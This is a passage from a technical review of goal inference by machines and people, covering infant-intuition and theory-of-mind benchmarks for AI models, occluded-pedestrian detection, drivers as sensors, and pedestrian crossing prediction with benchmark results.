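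Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned experiments of this kind into a test for programs. A simple shape moves around a grid in eight introductory scenes, and a final scene shows either an expected or an unexpected outcome. The program has to judge how plausible the final scene is compared with a paired version, according to *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), which proposes a Bayesian model for the test.

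The test covers five expectations:

- An agent that has preferred one object will go to it even if it has moved.
- A different agent may have different preferences.
- An agent may settle for another object if it can't reach the one it prefers.
- An agent that needs a key to remove a barrier will fetch the key only when the barrier is in the way.
- An agent that has taken efficient routes will continue to do so when an obstacle moves.

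The unexpected outcome usually resembles the introductory scenes more than the expected outcome does. For example, the shape may still take its old detour after the obstacle has gone. This exposes programs that have only learned to continue a familiar movement. Some scenes also test whether a program avoids forming an expectation when it has no basis for one. If an agent wandered inefficiently from the start, another inefficient route shouldn't be surprising.

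*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 11-month-old infants with neural networks on the test. The infants expected agents to direct their actions towards objects. The networks showed no comparable understanding of why the agents acted as they did, according to a summary published by the AAU, an association of American universities. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold) later tested a video transformer, which matched the infants more closely than the earlier recurrent networks had but still made characteristic errors.

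AGENT, a similar benchmark that Shu and colleagues published in 2021, compares programs with adults. It tests whether a program predicts that agents will have preferred objects and move towards them efficiently. Gandhi and colleagues point out that AGENT leaves out multiple agents, unreachable goals and irrational agents, and that its training and test scenes differ less than those in their own benchmark. That makes it easier for a network to pass by learning what the scenes usually look like. Both benchmarks test inferences about goals, so a program could pass them without being able to represent false beliefs.

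### Language models and household videos

In more recent benchmarks, the questions are in words. MMToM-QA has 134 videos of a person looking for everyday objects at home, along with written descriptions of the scene and the person's actions, according to *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025). Its questions are about what the person believes and wants. MuMA-ToM has scenes with two people. Its questions also cover social goals, such as whether one person is trying to help the other, and what one person believes the other's goal is.

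People answered 93.5% of the MuMA-ToM questions correctly, while the best multimodal models reached only 50 to 56% in the results cited by *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review from January. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, reported much higher scores in October. These are some of the percentages of correct answers:

| Observer | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals | MuMA-ToM: beliefs | MuMA-ToM: social goals | MuMA-ToM: beliefs about goals |
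|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

AutoToM combines a language model with Bayesian inference. For each question, it selects which mental states to consider and how they depend on one another. PIP-ToM, which Liao and colleagues developed, adds a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. It then adjusts the score of each possible answer according to the evidence available to that person.

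In one example, Jessica knows that a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin it is in the bedroom cabinet. A program that considers only her words may conclude that she was trying to help him, but one that also keeps track of what she knew can work out that she was misleading him.

People did better than GPT-5.4 alone, but PIP-ToM's average was slightly higher than the human average on both benchmarks. People kept a clear lead only on social goals, though a different system based on GPT-4o came close there, with 92%. Stronger language models have come out since GPT-5.4, so the remaining gap may already have closed.

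Small differences between a machine's score and the human score mean little, because the human score can come from only a few people. For *AffToM* (2026), a benchmark about emotions, five graduate students answered 50 questions each and got 222 of the 250 right, or 88.8%. With a sample of that size, chance could easily shift the result by three or four percentage points.

### Passing without inferring anything from behaviour

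Liao and colleagues also tested how often a program could answer correctly by simply choosing the answer that best matched what a person had seen or remembered. On MMToM-QA, this was possible for 290 of the 300 belief questions, and it gave the right answer every time. If somebody has just looked into an empty fridge, for example, a program can tell that they believe it is empty without analysing their movements. On the goal questions where matching was possible, it was right only 66% of the time. This may help explain why GPT-5.4 scored 98% on belief questions and 50% on goal questions.

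Another shortcut is to answer from the true state of the world, which works as long as the person is right about it. When Liao and colleagues let PIP-ToM use everything that had happened, including events the person hadn't seen, its accuracy on MMToM-QA's goal questions fell from 90% to 76% with GPT-4o. They examined 121 questions that the original version had answered correctly and the altered version had not. In 63% of them, the altered version had relied on information the person didn't have or on the overall course of events.

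Written descriptions also make the task easier, because they state what the person is doing. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on MMToM-QA without any text. The model got 38% right, and 66% after the researchers adjusted its internal activity using examples from the benchmark's training set. A car's cameras don't supply written descriptions either, so these results are closer to its situation, though larger models might do much better. Realistic scenes are also difficult. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes MOMENTS, a benchmark based on short films, on which seeing the video generally helped models, but they still had trouble using it well.

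### People watching machines learn

People also try to work out what machines are going to do, as a pedestrian does with a car. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (*Can You See How I Learn?*, 2025) studied what people infer when they watch a machine learn by reward. Nine people first watched a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and described what they thought was going on. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although safety wasn't part of its reward.

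In a larger study, 34 people watched clips of a cleaning robot and a robot arm that had to push a box of medicine across a table. The clips came from the beginning, middle and end of training, and people's estimates of how much each robot had learned followed its actual progress. Although they had read a description of the rewards, some thought the arm wanted to place the medicine safely for the patient, when its reward depended only on the distance to the target and on getting the box there.

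Participants also overestimated how much the robots reasoned. One thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants, but its program only learned a value for each move from each square. Early in training, when the robots still made many mistakes, participants often inferred that the robots wanted to learn about their surroundings. This may be partly because participants were answering direct questions about the robot's goals and knowledge.

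These errors would matter on a street. If a car slows down to turn, a pedestrian may step out because she infers that it is letting her cross.

### Watching without taking part

In some ways, the observers in the maze experiments had an easier task than a driver. The researchers told them that the dot was an agent and gave them a list of three goals, and the dot's whole path stayed on the screen. A driver has to notice the pedestrian first and think of the possible goals, often in a second or two. But pedestrians also provide evidence that a dot can't, such as a glance at the traffic or a raised hand. So we can't tell from these experiments whether people would infer goals better or worse on a street.

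The observers also had no effect on what they were watching. Hilpert and colleagues chose this set-up because a person who teaches a robot also changes its behaviour, which makes it hard to tell what the person has understood. Drivers also change pedestrians' behaviour. A driver who thinks a woman at the kerb is going to wait will drive on, which forces her to wait. If she wanted to cross, the driver predicted her behaviour correctly but was wrong about her goal.

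## Traffic studies: detecting people in view and inferring people out of sight

A car has to detect a pedestrian in its sensor data before it can infer her goal, but a pedestrian behind a van may leave no trace in that data. To find her, the car needs either a signal that gets around the van or a clue from somebody who can see behind it.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

Many driverless cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. A neural network trained on labelled pictures draws a box around each person it finds in the camera image. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 133 billionths of a second has hit something 20 metres away, and many such measurements together trace the outline of a body. Radar does the same with radio waves. Its picture is much coarser, but the frequency of the echo also shows how fast an object is approaching or moving away. Low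 sun can blind a camera but not lidar or radar, and radar also works well in rain and snow.

Detection gets much harder when an object hides part of a person. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector tested on KITTI, a widely used collection of street recordings, missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding any joint of the body raised the miss rate, and that detectors missed people most often when the lower body was hidden, as when somebody stands behind a parked car. Detectors also missed people with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart, and people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back. Both patterns apply to the woman at the kerb, who stands with her legs together while she waits and is side-on to the car when she crosses.

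A car's camera takes several pictures a second, which gives the car many chances to notice a largely hidden pedestrian. But the same bonnet hides her legs in every picture, so a detector that misses her once is likely to miss her again. If the misses were independent, she would go unnoticed in ten pictures in a row only about twice in a million times.

It would help if the car could at least detect when part of a pedestrian is hidden. *Occlusion for Free* describes a score for this that needs only one camera. It compares two estimates of the pedestrian's distance, which tend to disagree when something hides part of the body. A heavily hidden pedestrian scores higher than a fully visible one 91% of the time, and a partly hidden pedestrian does so 78% of the time. These results cover only pedestrians that the detector found, so the hardest cases are under-represented.

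### Signals from behind the van

Radio waves bounce off walls and vehicles, so a radar echo can come from a person outside the car's direct view, but it is difficult to work out the path the echo took. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (2025) describes a method for locating people who run out between parked cars ("NLoS" stands for non-line-of-sight). Radar measures distances precisely, but it returns too few points to show where the reflecting surfaces are. The method therefore uses a camera as well to work out how the parked cars are arranged, then traces the path of each echo among them.

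Such echoes are faint. In *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface*, Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram (2026) used a panel to steer radio waves into an area that the radar couldn't see. The radar detected people walking there by their micro-Doppler signature, the rhythmic change in frequency that swinging arms and legs produce. This signature would also help to tell a person from an object, though somebody standing still would hardly produce one. The approach only works at corners that have such a panel, and the experiment used 5.5 GHz, whereas car radars usually work at around 77 GHz.

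Another car, or a camera on a lamp post, may have a clear view of the person and could send her position by radio. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* that such links help in some places but can't deal with every blocked view. A radio link can't help if nothing with a transmitter has a view behind the van. Delays can also make the reported position out of date, since a child running at 3 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in a fifth of a second.

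### Other drivers as sensors

A car without a radio link can still reveal something, because its driver reacts to what they see. Take the parked van again, with its 2% chance of hiding somebody who is about to step out, but suppose now that an oncoming driver brakes 90% of the time when somebody is there and 10% of the time when nobody is. If the driver brakes, the posterior is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.018}{0.116} \approx 0.16$$

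The probability is now eight times as high, but five out of six times that a driver brakes, it is still a false alarm. The result depends heavily on how often drivers brake for other reasons. If they did so only 1% of the time, the probability would be 65%. If the driver doesn't brake, the probability falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

In *People as Sensors*, Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017) measured how drivers react instead of assuming it. Five people made 1,440 short runs in a simulator, driving towards a crossing at 10 to 15 miles per hour. In half of the runs, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop and either crossed boldly, waited for the car to slow down, or just stood at the roadside. The researchers then placed an imaginary second car behind the first, in the next lane, where the first car blocked the second car's view of the pedestrian.

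The researchers divided the hidden area into squares and sorted the drivers' behaviour into ten typical patterns of distance, speed and acceleration. For each square, they counted how often each pattern occurred when the square was occupied and when it was empty. They then used Bayes' rule to turn a driver's behaviour into a map of where a pedestrian might be. They scored each map by how far its occupied and empty squares were from the nearest matching squares in the true map, so a perfect map would score 0. Maps based on the driver's behaviour averaged 0.17, compared with 1.09 for standard maps that ignored the driver.

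The advantage was largest at the start of the runs, with scores of 0.22 and 1.86. Drivers had not yet had much time to react to anyone, so part of the advantage probably came from something else, such as the model having learned where people tend to be in this scene. The model also learned from the same five drivers who supplied the test data, and they met a pedestrian in every second run. The same braking is much weaker evidence of a hidden pedestrian on a street where only one van in 50 hides somebody.

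The researchers also tried the idea on JAAD, a set of 346 video clips from real streets that describe the driver's behaviour only in broad terms. They compared the probability that the model gave to the pedestrian's true position with a guess that treated all hidden positions as equally likely:

| What the driver was doing | Equal guess | Using the driver's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.064 | 0.257 |
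| Slowing down | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.064 | 0.002 |

A stopped car was very informative. But when a driver kept moving fast despite a pedestrian, the model gave the true position a probability 32 times lower than the equal guess did. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the poor results for steady speeds to a lack of examples and context. A car relying on this model would be least prepared for a hidden pedestrian when the driver in front was failing to give way.

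### Combining several drivers

One action can have several explanations. A driver who keeps a steady speed may be on an open road or in a stream of traffic. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, trained a network that represents these possibilities separately. It takes one second of a driver's movements and assigns probabilities to 100 maps of the area ahead of the driver.

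The program then combines the maps from all visible drivers. If one driver's behaviour suggests an 80% chance that a square is occupied, the program assigns 76% of the weight to "occupied" and 19% to "empty", and leaves 5% undecided. If a second driver's behaviour suggests the same chance, the combined estimate that the square is occupied rises to 92%.

This is reasonable only if both drivers reacted to the hidden road user independently. In the example with the van, a second driver braking independently would raise the probability from 16% to 62%. But if the second driver brakes only because of the first driver's brake lights, the probability should stay at 16%.

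Itkina and colleagues used INTERACTION, a collection of traffic recordings from above, which show the road users that a car at street level couldn't see. They trained and tested the program at one busy junction without traffic lights, and the test covered 578 cars. For comparison, they also gave their fusion method to the earlier approach by Afolabi and colleagues. These are the shares of hidden squares that each classified correctly:

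| Method | Occupied squares | Empty squares | All squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues' driver model | 83% | 68% | 68% |
| Itkina and colleagues' network | 66% | 72% | 72% |

The network did better overall because most hidden squares are empty. It was worse at recognising the occupied squares, where a car could hit something. Itkina and colleagues explain that the older model leans towards "occupied" in the areas concerned. They also scored the maps by distance, as in the simulator study, and the network did slightly better, with 1.35 against 1.40. The network runs at 56 updates a second, which is fast enough for a moving car. The hidden road users were vehicles, so the test doesn't show how well drivers' behaviour reveals a pedestrian.

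*Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) shows that the task remains hard on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a larger and more varied set of recordings. An earlier program, SceneInformer, places points 1.5 metres apart in the hidden areas and estimates whether each is occupied. Only about 18 in every 1,000 points that it marked as occupied were occupied. Its training penalised a missed road user 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, so it learned to mark many points around each likely position.

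Their own program, MatchInformer, pairs each hidden road user with a single prediction during training and penalises near misses only slightly. They scored both programs with a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, and counted predictions within 2 metres as correct. MatchInformer raised the score from 0.27 to 0.40 when few other road users blocked the view, and from 0.18 to 0.28 when many did. Some hidden road users had been in view shortly before, which made them easier to locate. In one scene shown in the paper, both programs missed a car that had never been in view.

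### Robots in a crowd

Pedestrians react to one another too. In *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to cross a space where six people were walking. The robot could see only 3 metres, and people could also block its view of one another. Somebody in view who slowed down or swerved for no visible reason might reveal a hidden person.

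The robot learned by reward. Some versions also had extra training, in which a network that saw only the robot's limited view learned to produce the same internal summary of the scene as a network that saw everything. Mun and colleagues ran the same training on a robot that did have a full view. These are the shares of test runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision:

| | Limited view | Full view |
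|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 82% | 87% |
| With the extra training | 91% | 97% |

With the extra training, the robot with a limited view did better than a robot that could see everyone but didn't have that training. But the extra training helped about as much when nobody was hidden (10 percentage points, compared with 9), so most of the gain may not come from inferring hidden people. The robot's maps also give little evidence of such inference. In the hidden areas, its estimate was hardly closer to the truth than a map that left them blank (398 against 400 on a distance score where lower is better). Mun and colleagues note that the robot learned to represent what mattered for its route rather than to draw an accurate map, so its internal summary may hold useful information that the score doesn't measure.

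The simulated people didn't react to the robot, so it couldn't rely on them to step aside. In a trial with a real robot, three people suddenly turned right. The robot inferred that somebody was hidden on the left and avoided a collision.

### Inferring the goal and the hidden object together

A car that slows down before a junction may be giving way to someone out of sight, or its driver may just want to turn. Methods that treat drivers as sensors usually ignore the drivers' goals, and most goal recognition ignores hidden objects. Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, infer both at once. Their program, GOFI, considers every combination of a goal $g$ and a possible set of hidden objects $z$. For each, a planner finds the cost $c^*$ of the best route, and the cost $c^+$ of what the driver has done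 so far followed by the best way to continue. The posterior is

$$P(g, z \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto e^{\beta (c^* - c^+)}\, P(g)\, P(z)$$

Suppose a car ahead stops for 4 seconds at a junction where a building hides the oncoming lane. Its driver is equally likely to want to go straight on or to turn across that lane, and there is a 10% chance that a hidden car is coming. With $\beta = 1$ and costs in seconds, the four combinations come out as follows:

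| Driver's goal | Hidden car coming? | Prior | Time wasted by stopping | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | No | 45% | 4 s | 12% |
| Straight on | Yes | 5% | 4 s | 1% |
| Turn | No | 45% | 4 s | 12% |
| Turn | Yes | 5% | 0 s | 74% |

The stop makes sense only if the driver wants to turn and somebody is coming. The probability of a hidden car therefore rises from 10% to 76%, and the probability that the driver wants to turn rises from 50% to 86%. If a program considered only goals, the stop would be equally pointless under either goal, and the probability of a turn would stay at 50%. If a program assumed the driver was going straight, the probability of a hidden car would stay at 10%.

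Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenes, each with one visible car, two possible goals and one hidden obstacle. In one scene, the visible car blocked the observing car's view of a pedestrian and slowed down for them. In another, it changed lanes to get around a stopped vehicle and then moved back. The probability GOFI gave to the hidden obstacle rose in all four scenes. A version that inferred only goals gave the true goal a lower probability than GOFI did, and in one scene it settled on the wrong goal.

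They also tested two of the scenes with no obstacle and the other goal for the driver. The lane change at first raised the probability GOFI assigned to an obstacle. Once the driver turned off the road, the goal alone explained the manoeuvre, and the probability returned to its prior of 10%.

The observing car chose its actions by simulating many possible futures, sampling the goal and hidden obstacle for each from their posterior. It completed more runs without a collision than a version that planned only for the most likely combination of goal and obstacle, because that version ignored unlikely but serious dangers. In three of the scenes, Hanna and colleagues let the car see the obstacle once it came into view. The car with GOFI then avoided every collision, while the version that inferred only goals still had some, partly because it could revise its plan only once a second.

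GOFI needs two plans for each combination of a goal and possible hidden objects, and each additional place where something might be hidden doubles the number of combinations. With two goals and five such places, it needs 128 plans for each visible car. These plans can run in parallel. GOFI also needs a list of the places, which the researchers supplied by hand.

A car can use the same reasoning to decide that it can go. In a test scene from *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a car waits to turn onto a main road, and a building blocks its view to the right. A car coming from the left stops for a long time and shows no sign of turning. The waiting car infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking the other car's path and uses the gap to turn left.

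### A hidden traffic light

Drivers' behaviour can also reveal the colour of a traffic light that the car can't see, and the colour affects who is likely to cross next. The program in *Agent-aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) treats each visible driver as somebody who can see the light and mostly obeys it. In tests on 21 difficult recordings of junctions, the program was right about the light 74% of the time with no view of it, compared with 90% when it had whatever view the camera provided.

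The standard method smooths the camera's readings over time and ignores other drivers. With a normal view, it was right 88% of the time, nearly as often as the new method. But when the researchers removed the first 80% of the time the light was visible, the standard method was right only 41% of the time and the new one 75%. In one recording, glare hid a light from the camera for 9 seconds. The light turned green after 2 seconds and the first driver reacted after 4, so an observer that relies on drivers has to wait for them to react. The new method also took about 40 milliseconds per visible car, so with three cars it would take longer than the 100 milliseconds between sets of readings.

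*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes how the makers of nuPlan, a large set of driving recordings, inferred the states of traffic lights from the movements of cars. This method recovered 5.2 times as many light states as a camera-based detector did. But they labelled the recordings afterwards, so they could use what each car did next, which isn't yet available to a car on the street.

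### Driving as if somebody were there

A hidden person leaves no clue if nobody in view can see them or reacts to them. They may simply run out, as a child did in front of a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica in January 2026. The cautious alternative is to assume that somebody may always emerge, and to drive no faster than the car can stop in the distance it can see to be clear. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time before the brakes take effect and $a$ the deceleration, the stopping distance is

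$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Solving this for the speed gives the highest safe speed for a given distance:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

Suppose the brakes take effect after half a second and slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. At 40 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the car will still be going at 35 km/h when it reaches her. To be able to stop within 8 metres, it has to pass the van at no more than 26 km/h.

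If the car slows down gently, drives 30 metres at the lower speed and then speeds up again, it loses about 2.1 seconds. Only one van in 50 hides somebody who is about to step out, so a car that slows for every van loses about 105 seconds for each such person. Whether this is too much depends on how the designers weigh the passenger's time against the pedestrian's life.

The choice of 8 metres is a compromise. As the car draws level with the van, somebody could appear right in front of the bumper, and a rule that allowed for this would bring the car almost to a halt. Some planners therefore assume a top speed for hidden people, so that a person needs time to get from the van into the car's path. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe early methods that assumed the worst about hidden vehicles, for example that an endlessly long one would emerge at maximum speed. They warn that such caution can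 bring dense traffic to a standstill and can make the car dangerously unpredictable.

Wang and colleagues measured the cost of caution in a simulator. A car had to pass a parked truck from behind which pedestrians walked out at random, on average about every six seconds. Their own method simulates many runs from each position and speed to estimate the risk of a collision, and slows the car only when the risk exceeds a set limit. The table shows the average journey time and the share of runs without a collision, for three starting distances and speeds:

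| Method | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 55.5 s, 100% | 31.4 s, 98% | 22.6 s, 98% |
| Always stops at the junction | 34.6 s, 96% | 28.8 s, 96% | 25.3 s, 98% |
| Limits the estimated risk | 26.9 s, 98% | 23.5 s, 98% | 11.2 s, 100% |
| Ignores hidden people | 32.7 s, 100% | 9.3 s, 74% | 14.9 s, 90% |

Braking whenever there was any risk roughly doubled the journey time in two of the three settings. Each combination was run only 50 times, so the difference between 98% and 100% is a single collision. The new method also had an advantage it wouldn't have on a street, because its risk estimates came from the same simulator and so reflected how often people walked out there. Its limit on the risk of a collision was 5% or 10%, which is far too high for real traffic.

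### How strongly to expect somebody

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a car that starts with a prior probability that a pedestrian is hidden behind an obstacle and slows down accordingly. The car tracks many hypotheses about where the pedestrian might be and how they might move. At first, the imagined pedestrian in each hypothesis soon walked into view, and the car rejected the hypothesis when it saw nobody. Its probability that somebody was there fell to zero while the obstacle still blocked its view, so it sped up and hit the pedestrian. Chen and colleagues corrected this by returning the imagined pedestrian to the starting point for as long as the car can't see that spot, because failing to see somebody is evidence of their absence only if the car would have seen them.

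Over 600 simulated runs per setting, the prior made an enormous difference:

| Prior that somebody is there | Runs with a collision | Average time when there was no collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5% | 8.7 s |

A car that always slowed to the same low speed near the obstacle collided in 41% of runs, and in 87% of the runs where the pedestrian rushed out at the last moment. The fixed speed was evidently too high for the car to stop in time, so this result doesn't count against the stopping-distance rule. A car trained by reward collided in 27.5% of runs. It never hit the pedestrians who rushed out, but it took nearly the same path whatever the pedestrian did, which failed with the more hesitant ones.

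Collisions also fell when the car planned for the chance that some of the possible pedestrians might suddenly surge forward, turn back or freeze. With a prior of 0.8, the collision rate fell from 9.5% when the car planned for no such behaviour to 2.3% when it did so for 80% of the possible pedestrians, and the journey took 1.2 seconds longer. A planning step took about 18 milliseconds in the main experiments, well within the time a car has to plan.

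The simulated pedestrian was there in every run, so a high prior could never be wrong. On the street with the vans, the correct prior is 0.02, and a planner with these settings would hardly slow down. Because the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by a penalty, designers could get the same caution with the correct prior by raising the penalty. If they inflate the prior instead, the car will also misjudge the evidence from other drivers. With a prior of 0.8, it would put the probability that someone is there at 97% if an oncoming driver brakes and 31% if the driver doesn't. The correct figures are 16% and 0.2%.

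A better prior would depend on the scene. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that processes both images and language could supply it, for example by assigning a higher probability to a hidden pedestrian when a bus has stopped at a crossing. They haven't yet tested this idea or tried their method on a real car.

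## Traffic recordings: predicting what pedestrians and drivers intend

Once the car has detected the woman at the kerb, it has to predict whether she will step out. Researchers usually pose this as a yes-or-no question about recorded video: given half a second of footage, will this person start to cross one to two seconds later? At 40 km/h a car covers 11 to 22 metres in that time and needs about 16 metres to stop, so a correct answer often comes early enough for the car to stop.

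### What viewers think a pedestrian wants

Most of this research uses two collections of video filmed from cars. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced JAAD, a set of short clips from North America and Europe. It has detailed behaviour labels for 686 pedestrians, of whom 495 cross. The full collection also includes about 2,100 people who are further from the road and don't cross.

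*PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset with six hours of footage and 1,842 pedestrians near the road. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), PIE's pedestrians vary more in appearance and behavior than those in JAAD, but its driving conditions vary less because all the footage comes from Toronto in clear weather.

PIE also labels intention. The researchers showed viewers about three seconds of video, usually ending 1.5 to 3 seconds before the pedestrian crossed or could have crossed, and asked whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. They relied on viewers because recording what people really wanted would have required interviewing them in the street and watching what they did after the car had passed. Five people in a laboratory rated every clip on a five-point scale, and ten people online also rated each clip. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90. The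 overall average was exactly "not sure" for only ten clips, which showed people who were distracted, for example by a phone. Bus stops near a crossing also confused the viewers.

By these ratings, 1,410 pedestrians wanted to cross. Of these, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. (York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page currently lists 519 and 894.) Only two people crossed even though the viewers hadn't thought they wanted to. The high agreement shows that most people interpret the clips the same way, but nobody asked the pedestrians whether the viewers were right.

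Rasouli and colleagues trained a network to predict the viewers' judgement. It was right 79% of the time, with an F-score of 0.87. A program that always answered "wants to cross" would do almost as well on the whole collection, where it would be right 77% of the time with the same F-score.

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) treats estimating intention, predicting action and assessing risk as separate tasks. The scores in the next few paragraphs are for predicting action, even where researchers call it "crossing intention".

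### A common test

Early results were hard to compare. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos found in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (2021) that some programs used a single video frame and others used up to ten seconds of video. Some predicted only what would happen in the next frame. About half of the studies also included footage of people who were already crossing, which raised the scores because those cases are easy.

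They therefore set common rules. Each program is given 16 video frames, about half a second, ending one to two seconds before the crossing begins. On PIE, the best existing programs they tested were right 83% of the time, and their own program, PCPA, was right 86% of the time. A program that used only the last frame was right 71% of the time, slightly less often than always predicting "won't cross" (72%).

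The benchmark also revealed a problem with adding easy examples. Programs trained on the full JAAD collection, which adds 2,100 people who don't cross, scored much better overall than programs trained on the smaller set. But they missed more of the people who were about to cross, which is the more dangerous mistake. The share of crossing pedestrians that three leading programs all missed rose from 3% to 10%, and the share that all three recognised fell from 69% to 40%.

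Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, list results under these rules from 2020 onwards. These are some of them, with F-scores for recognising people who cross:

| Program | Year | PIE: accuracy | PIE: F-score | JAAD: accuracy | JAAD: F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-GRU | 2020 | 82% | 0.69 | 84% | 0.65 |
| Pedestrian Graph+ | 2022 | 89% | 0.81 | 86% | 0.65 |
| PedFormer | 2023 | 93% | 0.87 | 93% | 0.54 |
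| GTransPDM | 2025 | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 0.64 |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 2026 | 93% | 0.87 | 89% | 0.73 |

The best scores on PIE have hardly changed since 2023. TrajFusionNet+ still misses about one in eight of the people who cross in PIE, and about a third of its crossing predictions on JAAD are false alarms. PedFormer has the highest accuracy on JAAD, 93%, but recognises fewer than half of the people who cross. Its accuracy can be that high because more than four in five of the pedestrians don't cross.

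TrajFusionNet+ is also slow. It takes 197 milliseconds on an ordinary graphics card, not counting the time needed to detect and track the pedestrian. With a simpler method for dividing the picture into road, pavement and so on, it takes 88 milliseconds and is almost as accurate, but that is still nearly all of the 90 milliseconds a car has for all its processing.

### Head turns, posture and the car's own speed

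The original JAAD program used the scene and the pedestrian's gait and head direction. Under the 2021 rules, it was right only 59% of the time on PIE. One difficulty is that the same movement can serve different goals. Somebody at a bus stop may look up the road, or step into it, to see whether the bus is coming.

Combining cues improves predictions. In Rasouli and colleagues' test of intention, a network given only a cropped picture of the pedestrian was right 69% of the time. Adding a wider view of the surroundings raised this to 71%, and also adding the pedestrian's position in each picture raised it to 79%. Position and movement helped most when the pedestrian was far away or partly hidden. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) combines the pedestrian's behaviour and location with the surroundings and the car's motion,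 and also reports that more cues improve predictions.

The car's speed is one of the strongest cues. Without it, the share of crossing pedestrians that TrajFusionNet+ recognised on PIE fell from 88% to 76%. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) tested models that process both pictures and text. Giving these models the car's speed, changes in that speed, and prompts that made the timing clear improved accuracy by up to 19.8%.

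This may be because pedestrians are more willing to step out in front of a slow car. But human drivers also slow down when they think somebody is about to cross, so a program that uses the car's speed may partly be copying the driver's inference, which it couldn't do in a driverless car.

### Unfamiliar streets

A car can't be retrained for every street, so Landry and Akhloufi also trained programs on JAAD and PIE together and tested the same program on each. They left out the car's speed, because JAAD describes it only in words such as "moving slow". The table compares F-scores:

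| Program | PIE: trained on PIE only | PIE: trained on both | JAAD: trained on JAAD only | JAAD: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-GRU | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| PCPA | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| TrajFusionNet | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Part of the drop comes from leaving out speed. TrajFusionNet+ scores 0.81 when trained on PIE alone without speed, so leaving it out accounts for 6 of the 10 points the network lost on PIE. Another network, from 2022, predicted that every pedestrian in the JAAD test would cross. Even this test is fairly easy, because the programs had trained on video from both collections. Gesnouin and colleagues had earlier trained programs on one collection and tested them on another, and Landry and Akhloufi report that many of those programs were closely fitted to their training recordings.

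*NightSteps* tests general-purpose models on night-time video from Amsterdam, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. Five people and two models watched the same 115 clips, each showing the two seconds before a person did or didn't step out:

| Observer | Accuracy | Crossing pedestrians recognised | Crossing predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 88% | 86% | 76% |
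| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 53% | 35% |

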